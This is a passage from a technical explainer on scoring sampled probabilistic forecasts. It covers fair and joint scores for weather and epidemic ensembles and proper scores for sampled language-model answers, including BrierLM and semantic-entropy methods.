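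His remedy, which he calls the trajectory transformer, is the network that processed each member separately. It has the same basic design but combines information across the six weeks of a single member's forecast. The members stay independent, so the fair CRPS works as intended. The spread–error ratio stayed close to 1 at every ensemble size he tried.

The drawback of this independence is that the network must correct an ensemble's mean and spread without receiving either as input. Most of the improvement came from removing the raw forecasts' average error in each place. For departures from normal temperatures, the gains were limited, and in the first week the corrected forecasts were slightly worse than the raw ones. Roberts presents the design as a proof of concept and also suggests training on large ensembles, if the dependence fades as members are added, or adding a penalty for unreliable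 spread.

Another possibility is a fair score designed for dependent members. Ferro defines fairness in this case by looking at each member on its own. The expected score should be best when every member has the same distribution as the outcome, whatever the dependence between them. For yes-or-no samples in which every pair has the same known correlation r, the fair Brier score is

(i/m − y)² − [1 + rm/(1 − r)] × i(m − i)/(m²(m − 1)),

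where i is the number of "yes" samples. Suppose two of four samples are wrong. The score is 1/6 if the samples are independent and half that if their correlation is 0.2. Positively correlated samples tend to be wrong together, so the disagreement among them understates how much their share varies by chance, and the score needs a larger deduction.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. The lowest correlation that m samples can all have with one another is −1/(m − 1), which occurs when the set always contains exactly the right number of "yes" samples. The deduction is then zero, and the unadjusted score is the fair one. This fits the earlier CRPS result that the unadjusted score rewarded evenly spaced choices.

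The formula is hard to use because the evaluator has to know the correlation between members beforehand, and forecasters rarely state it.

### When the evaluator does the drawing

An evaluator can remove the problem by drawing the samples from a system the forecaster supplies. The forecaster then chooses only the distribution the system draws from, and her expected fair CRPS is best when that is the distribution she believes. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which applies to a forecaster who controls the individual numbers.

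The evaluator needs samples that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence alone is not enough. The fixed numbers −3, 0 and 3 are formally independent, because knowing one gives you no new information about the others. A system that knows which of three samples it is producing can return the lowest number on the first request and the highest on the third. The evaluator therefore has to make every request identical, with no numbering and no record of earlier answers.

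A forecaster can also score better by returning samples that depend on each other, even if each has the right distribution on its own. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and a system draws X from that distribution, then returns X and −X. Either sample would pass any test of its individual distribution, but the pair has an expected fair CRPS of 0.33, compared with 0.564 for two independent draws. Two runs that share a random seed could produce such a pair, so the randomness has to be fresh for each run and outside the forecaster's control.

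The evaluator also has to fix the number of samples in advance and keep all of them. A developer who generates twenty forecasts and submits the three most evenly spaced, or who redraws until the set looks sensible, has chosen the samples, even though a computer drew every one.

Neural weather models can meet these conditions. Only the random noise differs between members, so the network receives no information about which member it is producing. Members can share a starting point because the samples need to be independent only given the current state of the atmosphere. Any later correction has to treat each member separately, as Roberts's trajectory transformer does. For a language model, separate calls with the same prompt nearly meet the conditions if no memory or shared seed links them, but a list of samples written in a single answer does not meet them.

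An evaluator who receives only a file of numbers can't enforce any of this. Three numbers look the same whether someone drew them or chose them, and the evaluator would need many sets to tell the difference. If the forecaster knows which score will be used and can change the numbers, the unadjusted CRPS seems safer. At worst, it encourages the forecaster to report evenly spaced quantiles that leave out the far tails, and a reader can still use those. The fair score encourages meaningless values for the lowest and highest samples.

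The risk is much smaller for forecasts that already exist. Fricker and colleagues wrote for people evaluating archived climate predictions, whose producers could not have known which score would be used. The archive they used does not state how to interpret its ensembles, but the ensemble members came from repeated runs of a climate model with slightly different starting conditions. Because such models are chaotic, the runs soon behave much like random draws, and a fair score is then appropriate.

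## What do joint samples show that separate forecasts leave out?

A single sample can cover many quantities. One run of an epidemic model gives the cases for every week of a season, and one run of a weather model gives a whole map. A user can calculate the same things from each sample as from the real season, such as the total, the height of the peak or the number of regions in crisis in the same week. The spread of the results across samples is a forecast of that quantity. Quantiles for each week can't provide this, because they don't record which values occur together.

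Suppose an epidemic will last ten weeks, with 1,000 cases in one week and 100 in each of the others, and every week is equally likely to be the peak. Each week has a 90% chance of 100 cases, so its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are all 100. A chart of these quantiles is a flat line, although every possible season peaks at 1,000 cases. The season's total is certain to be 1,900, but the ten medians add up to 1,000 and the ten 95% quantiles add up to 10,000. Only the weekly averages, 190 cases each, add up to the right total without any information about how the weeks depend on each other. In *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) describe more generally how summaries made separately for each date understate the extremes of individual curves.

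### Two repairs that need the same part

Suppose two machines in the workshop need the same spare part. If it arrives in time, both repairs finish this week, and otherwise both are late. Each of these has a probability of one half. Three forecasters all give each repair a 50% chance of finishing, but their samples combine the two repairs differently:

| How the samples combine the repairs | CRPS per repair | Energy score | Forecast chance that both are late |
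|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree (correct) | 0.25 | 0.354 | 50% |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.427 | 25% |
| Always disagree | 0.25 | 0.646 | 0% |

The CRPS here is a marginal score, which uses only the distribution of each quantity on its own, so it can't distinguish the three forecasts even with unlimited data. The energy score is a joint score, which uses distances between whole samples. It is the average distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two samples. If 1 means a repair finishes and 0 means it is late, the outcome is (0, 0) or (1, 1). Samples that always agree match the outcome half the time and are otherwise √2 away, an average distance of 0.707. Two such samples are also 0.707 apart on average, so the score is 0.707 − 0.354 = 0.354. Samples that always disagree are the same average distance apart but exactly 1 away from either outcome, so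 they score 1 − 0.354 = 0.646.

An evaluator can also score a single number calculated from the pair. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* proves that a proper score stays proper if the evaluator first applies the same calculation to the forecast and the outcome. Scored on the number of repairs that finish, the three forecasts have an expected CRPS of 0.5, 0.625 and 1. The same approach works for an epidemic's peak or the rainfall over a river basin. It needs joint samples, and it doesn't penalize errors that don't affect the chosen number. For a user with one clear decision to make, this seems better than a general joint score because the result is in units that matter to them.

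### Weak penalties for wrong dependence

The energy score is strictly proper, so a wrong dependence always worsens its expected value. But the difference can be tiny when there are many quantities. Suppose the workshop has many pairs of machines like the one above, each waiting for its own part. One forecaster treats all the repairs as independent. Another gets the dependence right but gives each repair a 60% chance of finishing instead of 50%. Their expected energy scores are worse than the correct forecast's by these amounts:

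| Number of repairs | Treating all repairs as independent | Stating 60% instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 4% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.13% | 2.0% |

The forecaster who ignores the dependence makes the same mistake about every pair, yet the penalty almost disappears. The energy score adds up the squared differences for all the repairs before taking a square root. With 100 repairs, about half of them differ between any two samples, so the distances are all close to √50. The dependence within pairs changes how much the distances vary around this typical value, but not the value itself.

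Studies of other distributions have found the same weakness. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* describes a 2013 study in which Pinson and Tastu tested the energy score on pairs of normally distributed quantities. The score responded more to errors in the mean than to errors in the variance or the dependence, and it distinguished forecasts less well as the number of quantities grew. Scheuerer and Hamill confirmed the weak response to dependence in 2015, using more quantities.

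The penalty for ignoring dependence varies with how the quantities are linked as well as how many there are. If all 100 repairs depended on a single part, treating them as independent would worsen the expected energy score by 41%. The penalty is small when each quantity is closely linked to only a few others, as neighbouring points on a large map often are.

Scoring each pair separately and averaging the results keeps the penalty at 21% however many pairs there are. But this requires knowing which quantities belong together, and it gives no incentive to get the dependence between pairs right.

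### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed a score that is aimed at dependence. The variogram score compares how far apart two quantities are in the forecast, on average, with how far apart they turn out to be:

VS(P, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p − |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p)².

Here Xᵢ and Xⱼ are two quantities from the same sample, yᵢ and yⱼ are their outcomes, wᵢⱼ is the weight given to the pair, and p is a positive exponent. In the two-repair example, the outcomes are always equal, so the observed difference is zero. The average forecast difference is 0 if the samples always agree, 0.5 if the repairs are independent and 1 if they always disagree. With a weight of 1, the pair contributes 0, 0.25 or 1.

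The choice of weights strongly affects how well the variogram score detects ignored dependence. With 100 repairs and equal weights on all pairs, ignoring the dependence worsens the expected score by only about 1%, because most pairs are independent and add only noise. With weight only on the 50 linked pairs, the correct forecast scores zero and a forecast that assumes independence scores above zero. Evaluators who don't know the links can give more weight to locations that are close together, as Scheuerer and Hamill suggest.

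The variogram score misses several kinds of error. Adding ten days to every repair in a forecast doesn't change its score, because the differences between repairs stay the same. In the example of two repairs, a forecaster who is certain that both will be late gets a perfect score of zero. Since the formula uses absolute differences, a forecast that the first repair will take two days longer than the second scores the same as a forecast of the reverse. The formula also uses only the average difference, so with p = 1, a difference that is always two days counts the same as one that is equally likely to be zero or four.

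The variogram score can also miss dependence among three or more quantities. Suppose the number of late repairs out of three is always zero or two, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. Any two of the repairs are then independent, so a forecast of these patterns gets the same variogram score as a forecast of three independent repairs. But if the repairs were independent, all three would be late one time in eight, and here that never happens.

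For these reasons, the variogram score is useful only alongside a score for the values themselves, such as the CRPS. It also favours forecasts that vary too little when there are few samples, as the Brier score does. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* gives a fair version that removes this bias.

### Epidemic curves

Forecasting hubs have begun to collect whole epidemic curves as well as weekly quantiles. Under the hubverse format described in *Model output*, a hub can ask for samples that are joint across weeks, places, both or neither. Joint samples may still be scored separately. *Tools for Scoring and Evaluating Hubverse Model Outputs* (Krystalli, Reich and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores each week and place separately by default. It uses the energy score only if the evaluator specifies which values belong to the same sample,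 and a wrong specification can mix values from different samples.

Bay, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score*, tested what scoring each time point separately misses. They simulated epidemics at 60 time points and made a second set of curves by shuffling the values at each time point between simulations. The shuffled curves jumped up and down implausibly but had exactly the same quantiles. They then scored sets of 100 curves from each group against a new simulated epidemic, and repeated this 200 times. The weighted interval score averaged 3,521.6 for both groups. The energy score averaged 749.6 for the original curves and 829.9 for the shuffled ones, or 11% worse. The difference is noticeable even with 60 time points, probably because the values along an epidemic curve are closely linked over many weeks.

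With real projections, the choice of score made less difference. For the 2023–24 influenza season, teams in the US Scenario Modeling Hub submitted 100 curves of weekly hospital admissions for each place under each of six scenarios, which combined three levels of vaccination with two dominant strains. Bay and colleagues ranked six models by the energy score and by the weighted interval score. The two rankings were identical in about half of the comparisons. Their average correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. With six models, a tau of 0.87 means that about one of the fifteen pairs is in a different order.

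This agreement could mean that the models had similar dependence between weeks, or that errors in the level of admissions dominated both scores. Bay and colleagues acknowledge that the energy score responds weakly to dependence, but argue that this should not rule it out because the main goal is to find the projections closest to reality. That argument is reasonable for choosing a model to predict admissions, but less convincing for a hub that began collecting curves to learn about peaks and totals, which it could score directly.

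Comparing states is also difficult because states with more admissions get worse scores. To correct for this, Bay and colleagues divide the energy score by the total number of admissions that occurred. But dividing by the outcome makes a score improper. Suppose a season is equally likely to bring 100 or 300 admissions. Errors count three times as much in the smaller season, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving it a 75% chance. Dividing by a number fixed in advance, such as the state's population, would avoid this.

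The hub's sample curves also aren't matched from one state to another, so they can't be used to calculate the chance that many states peak together. Bay and colleagues could pair the curves at random for one model because its developers had fitted the states independently. They did not calculate a joint score across states for the other models because they didn't know how those curves matched.

*Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,920 simulated COVID-19 curves with weekly quantiles made from them. The curves came from five teams and covered up to a year from July 2022 in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain. In 10% of the curves, the cumulative total exceeded that of the previous year. The curves also gave ranges for the size and timing of peaks. The weekly quantiles could not meaningfully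 provide any of these figures.

Another large difference came from how Sherratt and colleagues combined the models, not from the quantile format. For cases in Spain, the upper end of the 98% interval averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people when they pooled all the curves, and 173 when they took the median of the three models' quantiles. If only one of the three models projects a large wave, the median leaves it out. When they rebuilt each model's distribution from its quantiles and pooled those distributions, the result was almost identical to pooling the curves, so the quantiles had lost very little information about the range of cases in a single week.

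A user can also update old projections with curves. As new data arrived, Sherratt and colleagues gave more weight to the curves that had been closest to it, whichever model or scenario they came from. This narrowed the range of projected cases, but the forecasts scored about the same as unweighted ones (the median ratio of their weighted interval scores was 0.99).

### Weather maps trained one point at a time

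Several weather networks are trained using the CRPS calculated separately at each point on the map. This score has the same limitation as the one in the example of two repairs, because rearranging the samples at each point doesn't change it. Yet *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* reports that FGN, a model trained this way, produces skilful joint forecasts.

The score doesn't reward any particular dependence between points, so the dependence has to come from the network's design. FGN's developers chose its single, global noise vector to encourage coherent maps. The noise works like one coin toss that decides both repairs. The network calculates every point from the same noise, so neighbouring points with similar weather tend to change together. To make them change in opposite directions, the network would have to learn opposite responses to the noise, which the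 score doesn't reward. If each point had its own independent noise, the network would have to learn to blend the noise across points to make them change together.

Two other features of weather forecasting probably help. Most of a six-hour forecast follows from the current weather map, which already has realistic patterns, so the noise only has to supply the uncertain part. Networks also train on forecasts several steps ahead, and an unrealistic map at one step can worsen the CRPS at later steps because tomorrow's wind at one place depends on today's pressure pattern around it.

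Scoring each point separately doesn't guarantee a realistic map, and the problems tend to appear in the fine detail. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) uses sine waves to show why. At any one point, a wave with a random starting position has the same distribution of heights whatever its wavelength. When Lang and colleagues scored ensembles of eight waves point by point, the average CRPS was therefore the same for the right wavelength as for wrong ones.

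The remedy is to split each map into a smoothed version and the detail that smoothing removes, and to score each separately. Smoothing averages nearby points, and an average depends on how those points vary together. In the example of two repairs, the average is 0 or 1 if they always agree, and always one half if they always disagree. With three such parts, the score identified the correct wavelength.

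Lang and colleagues then compared two versions of ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS network, one trained with the original score and one with the two-part score. On forecasts for every day of 2019, the two versions had nearly identical CRPS, but the original version's maps had too much fine variation, with irregular contour lines where the real ones were smooth. The two-part version was closer to the real weather, although some error remained at the smallest scales. A comparison based only on the CRPS would not have shown this improvement. ECMWF now uses this kind of two-part score to train its operational AIFS ensemble.

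Replacing the CRPS with the energy score for the whole map does not solve the problem. In tests described in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, both scores controlled fine-scale variation poorly, and the energy score gave slightly worse forecasts in the tropics. This is consistent with the energy score's weak response to dependence among many quantities.

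The same researchers also calculated energy scores for small neighbourhoods, each a point and its nearest neighbours, and averaged the scores. They added the whole-map energy score with a small weight, because neighbourhood scores can't detect errors in long-range dependence. Forecast skill was about the same as with the CRPS outside the tropics and somewhat better in the tropics.

In further tests with twelve training scores, every score that treated spatial scales separately improved the maps. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the method used to separate the scales. These experiments used small networks and a coarse grid, with points about one degree apart, so the results may differ for full-sized models.

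Point-by-point scoring can also penalise a realistic map too heavily. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, it gets one penalty at the predicted location and another where the storm occurred. A blurred map that hardly shows the storm may score better. Meteorologists call this the double-penalty effect, and they reduce it by comparing averages over neighbourhoods instead of individual points.

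### From sampled paths to quantiles

General-purpose time series models have moved in the opposite direction to epidemic hubs, from samples to quantiles. The original Chronos draws a future path one step at a time. Each value depends on the values already drawn, so the path reflects the dependence between dates. But a forecast needs many paths, and the model must run again for every step. Its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, return quantiles for many future dates at once, which saves time and avoids the random error from estimating quantiles with a small number of paths. Chronos-2 can take several related series as input, but it still returns separate quantiles for each series and date.

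Separate quantiles for each day are enough for a shop that restocks daily, but a shop that restocks weekly needs a forecast of the total. Suppose demand on each of seven days follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 units. To have a 95% chance of meeting the week's demand, the shop needs about 44 units more than the expected total if demand is independent from day to day, and about 115 more if demand on all seven days rises and falls exactly together. The daily quantiles are the same in both cases, so they can't show how much extra stock the shop needs.

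Forecasters can add dependence after forecasting each date separately. They draw values from each date's distribution and link them into paths using a pattern of dependence estimated from past data. Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, point out that these methods usually estimate the pattern only from past values of the quantity itself. This makes it hard to use other information, such as a forecast of strong wind, to estimate how closely prices at different times will move together.

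Chen and colleagues used the energy score to train a network to produce whole paths of electricity prices. Each path covers ten periods of up to 15 minutes, beginning three hours before delivery. A seller needs the whole path because deciding when to sell depends on how the current price compares with later ones. In a trading simulation for the German market, the network's paths led to higher profits than those of two statistical methods that modelled dependence separately, although its statistical scores were only competitive with theirs. The test covered 200 days in 2019, before the pandemic and the energy crisis, so the advantage may not hold in more turbulent markets.

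## How can sampled text answers be scored?

The CRPS and the energy score need a distance between answers, and answers in words have no built-in distance. If the workshop owner asks how long a repair will take, 4 days is closer to 5 days than 8 days is, but if the owner asks which part has failed, "the belt" is no closer to "the motor" than "the wiring" is. An evaluator can still check whether two answers are the same, and for short answers that is enough for a strictly proper score.

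Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to a machine's fault being in the belt, 0.3 to the motor and 0.2 to the wiring. A mechanic then opens the machine and finds the fault. In the rest of this section, higher scores are better, as in most work on language models.

### What accuracy rewards

Most tests of language models ask for one answer and give a point if it is right. A model that samples its answer from its beliefs says "the belt" half the time and is right in half of those cases. Adding the corresponding products for the other parts gives an expected accuracy of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that always answers "the belt" gets 0.5. With only one sample, expected accuracy is linear in the probability of giving each answer, so a model scores highest by always giving the answer it considers most likely.

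Partly sharpening a model's answers also helps. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* describes a way to do this without access to the model's probabilities, by drawing two answers, keeping the answer if they match, and otherwise starting again. This raises the belt's share to 66% and the expected accuracy to 0.42.

Accuracy also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer, any guess with some chance of being right is better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. They propose telling the model a confidence target t, giving zero for "I don't know" and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects

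p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. Answering "the belt" has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the model should decline.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how a simple safeguard affects accuracy scores. Four models from 2025 each answered 4,326 factual questions twice, independently. Each model gave its first answer if it judged the two consistent, and otherwise declined to answer.

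| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed far more wrong answers than right ones for all four models, yet a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked them lower for using it. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering. The paper acknowledges that tests without a stated penalty have the advantage of being closer to ordinary use, since people rarely state one when they ask a chatbot something.

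Penalties for errors change when a model should answer, but when it does answer, it should still give the most likely answer. Given a thousand machines with the same symptoms, it would say "the belt" for all of them or "I don't know" for all of them, and nobody reading those answers would learn that one fault in five is in the wiring.

### Two answers and a deduction for repetition

An evaluator can reward honest sampling by drawing two independent answers, giving a point for each correct one, and subtracting a point if the two answers are the same.

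| The two answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Both right | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 1 |
| Both wrong, and different | 0 |
| Both wrong, and the same | −1 |

Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and let y be the right answer. Each draw is right with probability P(y), and two independent draws are both x with probability P(x)². The expected score is therefore

2P(y) − Σ P(x)²,

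which is one minus the Brier score summed over all possible answers. If Q is the true distribution of y, averaging over y gives

Σ Q(x)² − Σ (P(x) − Q(x))².

The first sum doesn't depend on the model, and the second is zero only when P and Q are equal, so the score is strictly proper for independent draws. *Proper losses for discrete generative models* points out that two draws are enough even if the possible answers are all the sentences up to some length.

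These are the expected results for the faulty machine:

| How the model answers | Average accuracy | Two-sample score |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from its beliefs | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Draws from the sharpened beliefs | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Always says "the belt" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Says "the belt" once and "the motor" once | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Always naming the belt, the most likely fault, earns 1 when the belt has failed and −1 when it hasn't, which averages zero. The last row has the same weakness as the fair CRPS, which a model can exploit by choosing its samples instead of drawing them independently. Two different answers never incur the deduction, so naming the two most likely faults earns a point 80% of the time, more than double what independent draws from the true distribution can earn on average. A model can easily do this if it writes both answers in one reply, so the evaluator has to request them in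 separate calls.

With more answers, the evaluator can average the score over all pairs, and the model then gains less by choosing its answers instead of sampling them. The best ten answers are five belts, three motors and two wirings, which score 0.45. Those proportions also happen to match the model's beliefs exactly.

A single pair gives little information about a model. For the honest model above, the standard deviation of the score is 0.82, so an average over 1,000 similar questions has a standard error of 0.026. That is easily small enough to distinguish honest sampling from always naming the favourite, but too large to detect the mild sharpening reliably.

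### BrierLM

Ordinary language models can avoid this noise because they calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). CALM, the model in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, doesn't calculate these probabilities, so it can't avoid the noise. It produces four tokens in one step, as a vector of 128 numbers. A separate network compresses each run of four tokens into such a vector, and can recover more than 99.9% of the tokens from it. CALM takes the preceding text and some random numbers, and produces the next vector.

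The probability that CALM produces any particular four tokens is the chance that the noise leads to a vector that decodes to them. No formula gives that chance, so CALM can't be scored with the usual measures of language models, which use the probability of real text. The developers could still train CALM with the energy score, using eight sampled vectors at a time. But the size of that score depends on how the compression network arranges its vectors, so it can't be used to compare CALM with other models.

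BrierLM compares the decoded text instead. The evaluator gives the model the beginning of a real passage, draws two continuations and applies the two-sample score to them and the real continuation. Looking at only the first token would ignore the rest of each run. A version called Brier-n therefore treats the next n tokens as a single answer, which matches only if all n tokens do. BrierLM is

100 × (Brier-1 × Brier-2 × Brier-3 × Brier-4)^(1/4),

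where each Brier-n is an average over many passages. If the four averages were 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02, BrierLM would be 7.7. The true distribution gives the best expected value for each average, and so for the combination. The fourth root does introduce a small bias, though, and it breaks down if one of the averages happens to be negative, so BrierLM needs a large test set.

Scores on this scale look low because text is hard to predict. Even a perfect model's expected Brier-n is only the chance that two independent continuations of the same passage match. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, ordinary models with 281 million to 849 million parameters scored between 6.05 and 8.98. The largest CALM, with 1.82 billion parameters, scored 8.53 and used 37% less computation per token than the ordinary model that scored 8.98.

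BrierLM closely tracked cross-entropy, the average logarithmic score per token. Across ordinary models of different sizes and stages of training, the correlation was −0.966 and the rank correlation was −0.991 (negative because lower cross-entropy is better). This is good evidence that BrierLM works for ordinary models, but the comparison can't include CALM, which has no cross-entropy. Most sensible measures would also correlate well here, because nearly everything about a model improves as it trains.

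The two measures can also legitimately differ because the Brier score, unlike the logarithmic score, hardly distinguishes a small probability from a tiny one. BrierLM therefore reveals little about how a model handles unusual text.

Samples also depend on settings such as the temperature and the number of generation steps. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that work with continuous vectors, distinguishes the distribution a model defines from the one its sampler produces. BrierLM scores the sampler's output, so changing a setting can change the score of the same trained network.

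### Different words, same meaning

Exact matching works poorly when answers are a sentence long. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to the belt having failed, but spreads its answers evenly over 100 wordings, one of which is the mechanic's. If the model is right, its expected two-sample score is 2/100 − 1/100 = 0.01, when it should be 1. If the model is wrong, its expected score is −0.01, when it should be −1. The score is still proper, but it mostly measures how well the model predicts the mechanic's phrasing.

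The simplest remedy is to restrict the answers to a list of parts, a name or a date in a fixed format. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. If the judge sorts every possible answer into groups that don't overlap, the two-sample score applies to the groups, and honest sampling is again the best policy. As intended, the score then ignores how the model divides its probability among wordings within a group.

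A lenient judge can let vague answers score higher than honest sampling. If the judge accepts "the belt or the motor" as a match for either part, a model that always gives this answer has an expected score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, compared with 0.38 for honest sampling. "Some part has failed" matches everything and gets a perfect score of 1. The judge's decisions don't sort answers into separate groups, because "the belt or the motor" matches both "the belt" and "the motor", which don't match each other.

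Grouping two answers only when each implies the other solves the problem. "The belt has failed" implies "the belt or the motor has failed", but not the other way round, so the two answers belong in different groups. The vague answer then never matches the mechanic's finding, and giving it every time scores −1.

Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups answers with this two-way test. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024 as a way to detect made-up answers. As *CoE* (2026) describes their method, it samples several answers, groups them, adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group (adjusted for length), and calculates

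−Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of group c. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that simple counts can replace the probabilities when a company doesn't release them. Ten answers split into groups of five, three and two have an entropy of 1.03, and ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero.

Semantic entropy measures spread and is not a scoring rule, because its formula doesn't include the outcome. A model that repeats the same answer ten times gets zero whether the answer is right or wrong. *CoE* makes the related point that each model in a team can be perfectly consistent while they all settle on different answers. The two-sample score uses the same groups but also compares them with the true answer.

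Small samples also make the estimated entropy too low, because they miss some of the groups. With two answers from the model in the example, the estimate is zero if they match and 0.69 if they don't. It averages 0.43, while the true entropy is 1.03. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that two common approximations of semantic entropy have this bias and that a newer estimator corrects it. The two-sample score doesn't need this correction, because it uses the chance that two answers match.

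### How well can software tell that two answers agree?

Later methods have mostly changed how they summarise the answers. Kernel language entropy (2024) replaces fixed groups with a network of links between answers, and a link is stronger if the two answers imply each other. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by their embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts lie close together. With such methods, the evaluator may have to choose how close answers must be to share a group. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), a low threshold groups only answers that agree strictly and a higher one allows broader groups, so the same answers can look certain or uncertain depending on the threshold.

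How answers are compared seems to matter more than how the comparisons are summarized. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested the usual tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A general-purpose embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact, such as whether Paris or Madrid is the capital of France. Models trained to detect implication made the opposite mistake, giving an average of only 0.29 to pairs of right answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming the capital.

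Both errors distort the two-sample score. If the judge treats Paris and Madrid as the same answer, every answer counts as right and every pair as a repetition, so the score is always 1. If it fails to recognize that a short answer and a long one agree, a model can avoid the deduction for repetition by varying the length of its answers.

Hoche and colleagues trained their own comparison model, which reads the question along with each answer. Each training example contained two right answers and one wrong answer to a question, and the model learned to place the right ones close together and the wrong one further away. They then used the model in existing uncertainty measures and calculated the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. The best version averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method, and the new comparison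 helped in 120 of 126 tests.

The training examples for Hoche and colleagues' model never paired two wrong answers. They say the model also recognises agreement on a wrong answer, but an evaluator who wants to use it for scoring should test that separately, because the two-sample score goes below zero only when two wrong answers match.

### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings also provide the distances that words lack, so an evaluator can skip the grouping and apply the energy score to them. Answers then no longer need to match exactly to earn credit, which helps with long texts, where exact matches hardly ever occur. If all different answers are equally far apart, the energy score reduces to the two-sample score, apart from its scale and direction. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) considers such distance-based scores for generated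 text, images and sound.

The score is proper for any fixed embedding, because the evaluator applies the same calculation to the samples and the outcome. Whether it is strictly proper depends on the embedding. If two texts have the same vector, a model can move probability from one to the other without changing its score. This is harmless if the texts are paraphrases, but not if they give different causes, such as the belt and the motor.

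Texts that are merely close together cause a milder version of the problem. With vectors of length one, a similarity of 0.91 corresponds to a distance of 0.42, and unrelated texts are about 1.41 apart. So if the answer is certainly Paris, a model that always says Madrid in an otherwise identical sentence gets a penalty of only 0.42, less than a third of the penalty for an unrelated answer. A correct answer in very different words could get a larger penalty than the Madrid answer.

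The distance formula also affects whether the score gives an incentive to report the right spread. For vectors of length one, replacing "the same" in the two-sample score with the cosine similarity of the embeddings, the kind of similarity that Hoche and colleagues measured, amounts to using the energy score with an exponent of 2. That exponent gives no incentive to report the right spread, whereas the usual exponent of 1 gives one.

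### Scoring the claims in one text

Some answers express their uncertainty in words, such as "the belt is probably worn, but the motor is fine". An evaluator can score a single text of this kind without sampling. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to students' reviews of each other's homework. A language model lists the points that instructors' reviews raise, such as whether a proof's base case is correct. For each point, it decides whether the student's review agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it. A point the review doesn't mention is treated as a forecast equal to that point's usual frequency. The review's final score is the average of the proper scores for each point.

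The language model only reads the review and does not grade it. This matters because, in earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite, invented comments can raise a review's expected score when a language model grades it directly. Under the rubric, an invented comment about a listed point counts as a confident forecast, and it lowers the student's score if the instructor disagrees. The method can also handle degrees of confidence, for instance by reading "likely correct" as 70%, though the reviews in their data almost never included such wording. It scores each claim separately, so it doesn't test whether a text conveys which faults tend to occur together.

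## Do a language model's samples match the probabilities it states?

This question needs two tests. The first is whether a model can sample from probabilities it is given. If a prompt says that a machine's fault is in the belt with probability 0.5, the motor with 0.3 and the wiring with 0.2, and asks for one random draw, the model should answer "the belt" in about half of many separate calls. The second is whether the model gives an answer as often as that answer is right. If a prompt describes a faulty machine without giving probabilities, and nine in ten answers are "the belt", that answer should be right in about 90% of such cases. A model could pass the first test and still be consistently wrong about machines.

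### Drawing from a distribution in the prompt

Meister and colleagues made an early comparison of three ways to get a distribution from a model. They asked models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer survey questions. They read off the probability the model gave each option as its next token, which is what a one-word answer in a separate call would draw from. They also asked for a list of 30 simulated answers, and for the percentages themselves. These are the average total variation distances from the real responses:

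| Model | Token probabilities | List of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
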